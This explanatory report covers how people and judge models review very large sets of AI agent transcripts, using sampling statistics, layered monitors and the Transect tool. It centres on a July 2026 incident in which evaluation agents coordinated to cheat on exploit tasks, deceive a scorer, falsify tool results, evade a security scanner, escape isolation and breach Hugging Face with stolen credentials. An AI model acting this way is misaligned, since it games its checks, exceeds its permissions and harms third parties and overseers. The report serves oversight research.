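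Agents that run on the same model share weights, which can make them behave alike. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Their 1,300 transcripts are therefore a large sample of how these two models behaved under those conditions, but they cover too few models to show how often AI models in general would behave this way.

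Messages can make the agents in a run even more alike. Suppose one agent finds a way to cheat and posts it where 99 others read it. If they all use it, a hundred transcripts contain cheating that came from one agent's idea. If that agent had not found the trick, all hundred might have been clean, and a reviewer who read them would have learned little about the next run. Something similar happened in July, when more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack joined in. The share rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. A sample of transcripts from the previous day would have been a poor guide to what these agents were about to do.

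Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If the sample comes in groups of *m* transcripts, and the correlation between two transcripts from the same group is ρ, then *n* transcripts are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 3,000 clean transcripts from 30 runs, with 100 agents in each, and suppose that ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the effective sample is about 275, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the agents in a run always behave alike, so that ρ is 1, the effective sample is 30 and the limit is 10%. Reviewers would do better to read ten transcripts from each of 300 runs. With ρ at 0.1, that sample would be worth almost 1,600 independent transcripts for the same amount of reading.

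Reviewers can estimate ρ when some runs contain the behaviour and others do not. A completely clean sample has no variation to estimate it from, so they have to rely on earlier runs or on what they know about how the agents communicate.

### Two estimates from the July 2026 investigation

Wijk and colleagues used random samples for two kinds of question, and both uses show how much a small sample can reveal about a record this large.

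The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity their transcripts contained. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message log, excluding file fragments, and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of these in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them to transcripts in the set. The search had therefore missed most of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set.

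The investigators repeated the test on the resulting 1,300 transcripts with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. (The categories in their table add up to 101, so one count is off by one.) They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but estimated that the transcripts record only a bit over 90% of it, because many have gaps or end early.

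The investigators also estimated the influence of one agent, a coordinator that assigned tasks to other agents. Those agents often passed parts of their tasks on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that came from the coordinator, directly or through other agents.

Wijk and colleagues do not give confidence intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate them. A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard choice for proportions, gives the following results.

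| What the sample measured | Count | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack messages with a writer in the first 285 transcripts | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| The same, in OpenAI's larger test | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Messages traced to an exact action in the 1,300 transcripts | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Messages traced at least to a likely author | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to just under 100% |
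| Agents with an assignment descending from the coordinator | 9 of 30 | 30% | 15% to 49% |

"Well over 95%" fits the best estimate of 99% but is slightly stronger than the sample alone can guarantee. The figure of a bit over 90% has some independent support. The investigators estimated that these agents lost 3% to 4% of their activity when the software reset their working environments, which is consistent with the gaps in the message test. The interval for the coordinator is wide, from about 180 to 590 of the roughly 1,200 agents, but it rules out a coordinator whose assignments reached only a few dozen agents or nearly all of them.

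The message test measures a share of messages, which may differ from the share of agents. An agent that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to contribute any given item in the sample as an agent that wrote one. The test would probably not have detected missing transcripts from some quiet agents, and it could not have detected a missing agent that read the board but never wrote anything.

These intervals also cover only sampling risk, not errors in tracing the messages. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol traced the 100 messages, with instructions to search exhaustively and to try other methods if their first ones failed. False matches would make the transcripts seem more complete than they are, and missed matches would make them seem less so. When OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the writers of the original fifteen messages, it found six in the same 285 transcripts, twice as many as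 the investigators had found. For the coordinator, a single missed link could hide a whole chain of assignments, so 30% could be too low regardless of the sample size.

### Sampling relations between agents

A reviewer can often establish a fact about a single agent, such as whether it exceeded its spending limit, from one transcript. Establishing a relation between agents may require two or more transcripts, and identifying the workshop's overspend required all three.

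This makes relations much harder to sample. If reviewers read 60 of 1,300 transcripts at random, the chance that they read a given agent's transcript is 60/1,300, or 4.6%. The chance that they read both transcripts of a given pair is

(60 / 1,300) × (59 / 1,299) ≈ 0.2%

If auditors read 60 of 1,300 transcripts, chosen at random, the chance that they read all three transcripts in a given group of three is about 1 in 10,700. To have an even chance of reading both transcripts in a given pair, they would need to read about 920. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 1,270, nearly all of them.

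A random sample can also make closely connected agents look isolated. Suppose each of the 1,300 agents works with ten others, which makes 6,500 partnerships. A sample of 60 agents would contain both partners in only about 14 of these. If the reviewers counted only links within the sample, the average agent would appear to have less than half a partner, and most would appear to have none. Reviewers who know the sampling rate can correct the average, but they cannot recover who worked with whom. Sampling can also change the whole pattern of connections. In 2005, Michael Stumpf, Carsten Wiuf and Robert May showed mathematically that a random part of a scale-free network, in which a few members have very many links, is not itself scale-free.

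However, reviewers often need only one of two agents' transcripts to see how the agents are related, because a message normally appears in the recipient's transcript as well as the sender's. A sample of 60 has a 9% chance of including at least one of two given agents, more than forty times the chance of including both. An agent with wide influence leaves evidence in many transcripts. If 50 other agents read its messages, a sample of 60 has a 91% chance of including at least one of those readers, and if 300 did, the chance is almost 100%. For example, a random sample of 30 transcripts had only about a 2% chance of including the July coordinator's own, yet nine of the 30 agents had received assignments that traced back to the coordinator.

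But a reader of those 30 transcripts alone might not have recognised all nine. When an assignment came through an intermediary, its origin may not appear in the recipient's transcript, so tracing it back may require the intermediary's transcript or the message log. Wijk and colleagues could follow such chains back from the transcripts picked by lottery because they had nearly all the transcripts.

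Social scientists have long used a similar method to study human networks. In 1961, the statistician Leo Goodman analysed snowball sampling, in which researchers draw a random sample of people, ask each to name a fixed number of contacts, then ask those contacts the same question. Reviewers who sampled agents this way would find far more relations between them than by reading the same number of transcripts at random. They would also over-sample agents with many contacts, and would have to correct for this before estimating how common a behaviour is.

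Small groups of agents that deal only with each other remain the hardest to find. If such a group has two agents, a random sample of 60 transcripts will miss both 91% of the time, and an auditor can't reach them by following other agents' messages.

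## What language models can read on our behalf

A language model can read every transcript in a record, including those of small groups of agents that a random sample would probably miss. Engineers use models to monitor agents during a run, so that someone can stop them, and to label or summarise stored transcripts afterwards to answer a reviewer's questions. Dubois and colleagues call any automated method of detecting patterns in logs a scanner, whether it looks for fixed strings of text or uses a language model. Scanners can be used both during and after a run.

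A judge model is a language model that labels, rates or summarises transcripts. Its output consists of claims about text that the reviewer hasn't read. How far the reviewer can rely on those claims depends on how often the judge model is wrong and whether anyone can check.

### Monitoring agents while they work

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was not enough for an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked it, the model continued in steps that could each look acceptable. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was working around the scanner, so anyone who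 read the whole sequence could see its purpose.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added trajectory monitoring, which checks an agent's sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. In one of them, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, explored its user's other machines, and tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI does not say how many actions the monitor caught or missed. It also warns that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay.

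A monitor can only catch problems in the runs it covers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July 2026 the company monitored the chains of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and in a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. It did not monitor the evaluations in which agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. The rule also covers all other tool use by its Astra models, which may be capable of severe cyberattacks.

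Someone also has to act on what the monitor finds. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Events in the months before the attack showed the need for such rules. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed.

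### Several layers of models

By October 2026, OpenAI had arranged its monitors in a sequence of four automated layers, followed by a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that examine patterns in a model's internal computation instead of its text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. In the second layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reads further back, checks what the evaluation was for, and can run code to examine the evidence.

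The reviewer model checks advanced training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without using the probes first. It runs at the end of each turn and at each compaction. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because an agent could otherwise work for longer than that during a long turn without being checked.

Monitoring is layered because a single monitor can produce too many false alerts for people to review. Suppose a company monitors a million transcripts a week, and 100 of them contain a serious problem. A monitor that catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts will produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and few people would keep reading them carefully for long. If a second model discards 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about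 180 cases, of which 81 are real. People can review that many, but they will never see the other 19 serious problems, and they couldn't tell from the 180 cases that any were missing.

OpenAI's system partly checks for such losses by sending a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear to the next layer, a reviewer model. If the probes clear a million stretches of activity and the reviewer model finds ten problems in the 50,000 it receives, OpenAI can estimate that the probes missed about 200. Most of those problems remain unfound, because each has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. The estimate also depends on how well the reviewer model detects problems. If it overlooks half of those it receives, the probes missed about 400.

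People make few of the decisions in such systems. At Anthropic, models make the decision on all but about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its software flags.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results for the new monitors. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. When a model reached the internet during a training run in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

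The September case is better evidence than the replay of the July attack, although it is only one case. OpenAI already understood the attack when it ran the replay. It had also used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall, the share of real cases they find, in retrospective reviews for similar behaviour. If the replay used these improved monitors, their success shows little about how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of incident.

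Those retrospective reviews also show what models can do after a run. OpenAI had models examine millions of rollouts (single attempts at a task) from earlier training and evaluation. The company found that one of the models behind the attack had increasingly probed infrastructure outside its tasks as training went on. A monitor that misses a constant share of cases can still show such a trend, even though its counts are too low. But the trend would be misleading if changes in how the agents wrote during training made the behaviour easier to recognise.

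### How Transect turns transcripts into a report

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a software organisation, have published Transect, a program that analyses long runs in five stages after they finish.

The first stage, ingest, converts the stored logs into a common format and numbers the turns. A turn here is a single output from an agent, which is much smaller than a turn in Claude Code. The numbers show the order of the outputs, but not the time between them or whether two agents were working at the same time.

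In the select stage, the user chooses a task and one or more attempts at it. By default, Transect uses the earliest successful attempt, so someone who wants to know why agents fail has to change this setting.

The scan stage uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens in each turn or the messages from a human operator, without using a language model. Judged scanners use one or more judge models to classify what the agent was doing. In the workshop example, a structural scanner could list the €1,700 for the hall and the €1,600 for lunch. A judged scanner could classify whether the orchestrator was "planning" or "estimating costs" when it set the two spending limits. Anyone can check the payments against the bank's records, but the right classification depends on what the two labels mean.

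Users therefore have to define the labels before the scan, in a file called a Spec that also describes the task. One Spec covers a family of similar evaluations. Pilditch and colleagues recommend writing it with experts on the subject and finalizing the labels before comparing runs. Transect's own judged scanners always include a "none of the above" label, because a judge that must choose between unsuitable labels may choose the same wrong one every time.

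The fourth stage, store, saves the results in tables that include each judge's individual answers. A second team can examine these tables later without calling the judges again, which matters because a judge may answer differently the second time.

The last stage, render, produces a report that opens in a web browser. Its main part is a timeline that lines up labels, token use, sub-agents and operator messages by turn number. A reviewer who sees an odd label can open the source turn and read what the agent wrote, which an ordinary summary doesn't allow.

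Transect builds on Inspect Scout, a library from Meridian Labs for writing scanners and running them over many transcripts. Scout's users design the analysis themselves. Dubois and colleagues used Scout directly on 1,247 transcripts from four models, for the study in which their keyword search missed many refusals.

Docent, from Transluce, lets a user explore transcripts through conversation with a language model. That suits a reviewer who does not yet know what to look for. But each question depends on the last answer, so two reviewers can ask different questions about the same record and reach different conclusions. Transect's fixed labels make an analysis easier to repeat, but they also make unexpected behaviour easier to overlook. Dubois and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers can start with a broad instruction such as "identify any errors", ask the judge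 to explain whatever it labels "other", and use those explanations to write narrower labels.

### A research run of 13 million tokens

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on one run from a series of evaluations. In each evaluation, an agent receives the question behind a finished but unpublished research paper and has to write its own paper. In this run, the agent had to devise a method that detects when changes in incoming data reduce the accuracy of a model that classifies table rows, and that ignores harmless changes. A human operator solved practical problems over a chat service but did not direct the research.

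The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, made 554 tool calls as orchestrator and started sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from the operator and went through eight compactions. Its sub-agents generated 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens.

To find out how the research proceeded, the team had a judge model label each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs with one of ten research activities or "other". The judge read each output in full, along with up to three outputs before and after it. It labelled only two outputs "hypothesising", and in both the orchestrator had already proposed a method and was planning to derive new theoretical results about it. By comparison, it labelled 27 outputs "evidence interpretation" and 56 "reflecting". It labelled none "analysis design", which covers the choice of statistical method.

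The timeline begins with a long setup period, when the operator mostly helped the agent get permissions for its tools. The agent then alternated between building tests and running them, and spent the last part writing and reviewing its paper. Token use follows the same pattern. The run used 14.5 million tokens, counting new input as well as output. Self-review and writing used 10.7 million of these, while developing ideas for a solution used only about 22,000, or 0.15%. The team that ran the original evaluation had similarly judged that the agents wrote thorough papers about what did not work but offered few new ideas.

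Someone who spent 17 working weeks reading the whole run might have formed the same impression, but would have had trouble showing anyone else what it was based on. Here, a critic can look up the two outputs, the definition of "hypothesising" and every answer the judge gave.

The evidence for a missing hypothesis stage is still weaker than it looks from the numbers. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the judge could give each output only one main label, so it may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. They also acknowledge that some of the agent's scientific reasoning may not appear in the transcript. The labels also cover only the orchestrator's outputs, which made up about 11% of the generated tokens. If a sub-agent had a new idea while reviewing a draft, its tokens would be counted under whatever the orchestrator was doing when it started that sub-agent.

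Some other findings depend much less on a judge model. A structural scanner found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, two thirds of them in the folder that held the paper. These records show which sessions could have learned something from which others, but not whether they used it. The team used rules and a judge model to try to establish why the agents had read the files, but 558 of the 922 cases remained unclear.

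The team also searched three public registries for the references in the agent's paper and in the human researchers' paper. It confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 references and found matching titles for eight more, which left 18 unconfirmed. Only four of the human researchers' 69 references were unconfirmed. A reference missing from the registries may still exist, but anyone can repeat the search and then look for the missing ones by hand.

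### Agreement between judges

The judge in this case labelled every output five times, and gave the same research label all five times for 474 of the 580 outputs (82%). Such figures measure reliability, which is how consistently a judge gives the same answer, rather than validity, which is how often the answer is right. Pilditch and colleagues stress that measuring validity requires comparing the judge's labels with something outside the judge, usually the labels of human experts who worked independently. The study had no expert labels, so it reports no error rate.

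Repeating a judgement removes some kinds of error and leaves others untouched. Suppose a judge has to answer yes or no and is wrong 20% of the time. If its errors are independent, so that each one is a fresh accident, at least three of five answers will be wrong with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A majority vote therefore reduces the error rate from 20% to about 6%. Suppose instead that the judge misapplies the definition of a label and gets the same fifth of the outputs wrong every time. All five answers will then agree on every output, but the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time, which makes this judge less accurate after voting than one whose errors are independent.

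Using several models as judges helps if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make some of the same ones. In the research run, the agent and the judge were both Claude Opus 4.7, so they could easily share a misunderstanding of what counts as a hypothesis.

Transect warns users when repeated answers agree less than 80% of the time on average or more than 95% of the time. One possible cause of very high agreement is that a label's name affects the judge's answers much more than its definition does. To test this, users can replace the names with neutral codes, keep the definitions, and see whether the results change.

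The program can also have a second model, the verifier, review the labels on which the judge was unsure or inconsistent, along with a random 5% of the rest. The verifier sees the judge's answer before giving its own, so its approval is not independent confirmation. If it changes 3% of the labels, the two models disagreed on 3% of them, and both may be wrong on others.

### How the set-up changes the answer

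A judge applies the rubric it is given, so small changes to the rubric can change the result. The rubric for the research run defines "hypothesising" as proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation. If the definition had included improving an existing method, or if each output could have had two labels, the count would probably have been higher than two. Pilditch and colleagues compare such choices to a garden of forking paths, a phrase statisticians use for analyses in which many individually defensible decisions can lead to very different findings. Publishing the rubric lets critics see which choices the analysts made, but they have to rerun the analysis with another rubric to learn how much those choices mattered.

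The judge may also receive only part of the text. The custom scanners in the research run read the orchestrator's outputs in full, but Transect's standard scanner for dividing a run into phases gives the judge at most 300 characters (about 50 words) of each message and each piece of reasoning. The scanner for sub-agents normally reads only the first 800 characters of their instructions, so it would label a sub-agent as surveying the literature if the orchestrator had asked for that, even if the sub-agent spent the whole time repairing code.

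Even a judge that reads a whole transcript may lack the context it needs. A trajectory monitor that followed each workshop sub-agent separately would miss the overspend, just as separate human readers would. A model's context window could easily hold three short transcripts, but not 1,300 transcripts of 300,000 tokens each. A person or another model therefore has to choose which passages the model will compare.

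Judges also produce more text. With five answers for each of the 580 outputs and two sets of labels, the research run required 5,800 judgements. If each came with a 50-word explanation, a person would need about 20 hours to read them all, compared with about 75 hours for everything the orchestrator wrote. Transect can also have a model write a headline and a short account of each phase. The measures of agreement apply to the labels but not to this prose, which a hurried reviewer will probably read first.

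### Measured error rates

Published error rates for judges of long agent transcripts are scarce and rough. Dubois and colleagues report promising performance on explicit signs of cheating but less promising performance on subtle ones. OpenAI's auto-review system uses a model to examine tool calls that need special permission before the agent makes them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July rollouts that OpenAI tested, but the result includes neither the exact share nor a false-alarm rate. In the investigation of the incident involving these rollouts, the first search for the writers of sample messages missed at least half of the identifiable writers.

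There is more evidence for shorter texts. In 2025, Anna Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 language models with human annotators on 20 collections of text and found that the models' agreement with the annotators varied greatly between tasks. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the variation is still a reason not to assume that an error rate measured on one kind of judgement applies to another.

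Without error rates, a judge's count is hard to interpret. Let *q* be the share of items that the judge flags, *s* the share of real cases that it catches, and *f* the share of other items that it flags by mistake. The true prevalence is then

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for a test's errors since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for medical screening in 1978. If a judge flags 4% of transcripts, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the prevalence is about 2.6%. If it wrongly flags 4% of the others, the same count is consistent with no real cases. Reviewers can estimate the judge's detection and false-positive rates only by having people label some of the transcripts.

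### Checking the checker

Defenders of machine reading can reply that people do not have to accept a model judge's labels on trust. Each label is linked to the turn it describes, so a person can read that turn and reject the label. People can check the most important findings and a random sample of the rest, just as an auditor who can trace any entry in a company's accounts to an invoice does not need to read every invoice.

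This works well for claims that something happened. A reviewer can read the two outputs labelled "hypothesising" in a few minutes and decide whether the label fits. A claim that something did not happen is harder to check because there is no turn to link to. The reviewer would have to read some of the other 578 outputs. If a random sample of 60 contains no hypotheses, as many as 26 of the 578 could still contain one, at 95% confidence. That would support the claim that the orchestrator seldom proposed new ideas, but not the claim that it did so only twice.

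The people who check the judge must also know the subject and label the transcripts before they see the judge's labels. Otherwise, like the verifier, they may approve an answer because it is plausible. To show at 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 90% of cases of some behaviour, they need 29 real cases, and the judge must catch all of them. If the behaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, they would have to read about 29,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 29 cases.

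Developers can avoid this by testing their monitors on known cases. OpenAI says it tests its own on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Known cases provide real examples that would take too long to find by reading at random. But they test monitors only on behaviour that someone has already discovered or imagined, so developers also need to audit ordinary traffic.

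The links must also lead to enough text for a reviewer to check the claim. One turn can show that sub-agent B paid €1,600. But if the claim is that the group overspent because the orchestrator expected both purchases to cost less, it needs links to three transcripts, and a reviewer who follows only one of them will find nothing wrong. When a claim covers hundreds of agents, a person may be able to check every step of the model's argument, but not whether the model left out steps that would have changed the conclusion.

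Finally, the agents' text has to remain informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how far models can control what they write in it. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over it. They call both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability. If they are right, a link may lead to an accurate copy of what an agent wrote that no longer shows why the agent acted. Activation probes do not depend on the agent's text, but this also means a reviewer cannot check a probe's result just by reading the turn it flagged.

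## How investigators reconstructed what 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could not have read the agents' transcripts themselves, so they had language models do most of the reading. Their report explains what they learned at each stage, how much they trust the result and which errors the models made.

### The incident and its records

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks noticed that they shared a software store with other agents and began leaving messages there. About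 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, which one of them started on July 8. Within four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues, they had a way to work out the flag for any task, but they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer. Some looked for information about it on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 had joined an attack on the company's servers. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on July 13.

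The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The transcripts include full chains of thought, and many are several million tokens long. The agents wrote each message as the name of a folder in the shared store, and the relevant part of the store held about 20 million files and folders. Agents started their messages with "zz" to make them appear first in the listing, which let the investigators pick out 1.2 million entries.

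Pieces of files made up 87% of those entries. A folder name holds little text, so agents that wanted to share a file cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each one separately. Grouping the pieces with a program reduced the 1.2 million entries to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, with some entries left unclassified. If a message averages 30 words, one person could read all 63,000 in about 130 hours.

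The messages were hard for human readers to understand without the agents' transcripts. In the first message on the board, an agent asked for ideas because a bug had "NO CONSUMER". Its transcript shows this meant that no other part of the program used the faulty code's output, so the bug could not reveal the flag. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

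### Twelve sweeps and a thousand pages

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of model computation, which OpenAI provided free. Between their first and last visits, OpenAI raised the amount of text their models could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts average 3 million tokens each, processing them all at the higher rate would take about ten minutes.

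The investigators ran twelve "classifier sweeps" over the full set of transcripts, searching each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping another agent with no benefit to one's own task. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in portions that fitted its context window and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour. It explained why it chose each entry and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directing many sub-agents, then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, checked their context in some of the transcripts, and wrote a report.

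The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, a person can read a thousand pages in about 35 hours, so the analysis had cut one person's reading from about a century to about a week. The investigators still had no time to read or use much of the analysis from three of the final sweeps. Two of these, on large joint projects and team structures, dealt most directly with how the agents worked as a group.

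The investigators read many board messages and selected passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents had picked out most of these passages, so the investigators' own reading also depended heavily on what the models flagged as important. The investigators' published analysis was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

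### Three visits

For the first visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts it had selected and a reconstruction of about 150,000 board entries. The investigators asked for additional material and received about 200 more transcripts, then the full copy of the board late on the last day. They interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers and had an analysis agent check 10 to 30 transcripts for a few kinds of behaviour. In their draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

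The investigators also misread "PHASEONE", a name that two agents used for themselves, after the program both had to break into. It appears in many messages, and until their third visit the investigators took it for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. One of the two agents had started the board. The other joined about ten hours later with a much larger budget, received a file of findings from the first, and became the main coordinator of the work on deceiving the scorer.

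On the second visit, August 5 and 6, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent looked for moments when an agent saw the time, and a program estimated the times in between. Tested on 139,000 known times, the estimates had a median error of about 12 seconds, although some near the start or end of a transcript could be hours off. These estimates let the investigators begin to order events on the board and in the transcripts. They also decoded many of the shared files and ran eight sweeps. By the end, they had a better idea of how agents reasoned about the ethics of the attack and how the agents' communication habits had changed from day to day. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, and did not yet know whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. Their test of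 sample messages also showed that most of the activity in the attack was missing from their transcripts.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts for a third visit on August 15 and 16. These came from a plain text search for agents that had used the main board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues had almost all the transcripts, so they could trace virtually any message to its writer. For each portion of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. The investigators could then match these lists to see which agent wrote a message, which agent acted on it, and what both were trying to do at the time.

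The investigators found that the coordinator had sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also worked out that most of the earlier activity belonged to three broad efforts: replacing the programs the agents had to break into, altering the logs, and interfering with the scorer. They found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests, though the sweep that found these missed other known cases.

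Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the investigators reached a decent understanding of many of these things only on the last day. OpenAI and the investigators had originally planned a single two-day visit. A report based on that visit would have left out the coordinator's role and the structure of the joint projects.

### Errors and confidence

Some of the analysis agents' errors were simple. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting events produced many false claims. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned only ten cases, so the investigators could read them all and discard several false ones.

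Errors of judgement were harder to detect. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Such errors all bias the account in the same direction, so they do not cancel out over a thousand pages. The investigators worry that their account may be too charitable about the agents' deceptions and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

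The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, deliberately deceived them in its analysis. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

Wijk and colleagues are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But they call a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time they had. One reader would need an estimated century, so even a hundred readers could not finish in several months.

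Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) takes the case as a sign that researchers have to give models extensive responsibilities even when some of those models behave badly. Greenblatt, who semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", concludes that no good approaches yet exist for understanding what AI "swarms" do and aim at. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but this did not make them good at explaining the incident, because each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and models can have trouble getting useful analysis from their own sub-agents. For the most important claims, the investigators tried to get the analysis agents to set out their evidence clearly enough for a person to check.

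Greenblatt expects later cases to be harder. The agents in July reasoned and communicated in natural language, and most of them were not much more capable than people. He also had no strong reason to think the models helping him would try to sabotage the investigation. He believes the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help that better models provide. His experience is unusually direct, but a single investigation cannot establish a trend. He also says the investigators mapped out the overall story and learned quite well how the agents reasoned about some important topics, including whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted.

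### Volume, missing data and restricted access

The length of the transcripts caused only some of the gaps in the investigators' account. Others exist because records are missing or because OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine.

| What remained uncertain | Main cause | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the summaries of many episodes were fair | Volume | Time for people to read the transcripts behind them |
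| What the final sweeps on joint projects and teams had found | Volume | Time to read the analysis |
| What agents did in the gaps left when the software reset their environments | Missing data | Fuller logging |
| Why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12 | Missing data | Records from the systems that ran the agents |
| What the main model would have done in other circumstances | Restricted access | Permission to run it |
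| How training had led to the behaviour | Restricted access | Access to training data, and a wider scope |

The investigators discovered the coordinator late for more than one reason. Between the second and third visits, the number of transcripts more than quadrupled, and the investigators came to understand the incident much better. The added volume alone would have made their task harder, so the missing transcripts must have been a large part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect, because they also had a higher processing limit and better methods on the third visit. They had also had a copy of the board since July 31, with many of the coordinator's messages under its own name, but for two weeks they still thought the name referred to a project phase.

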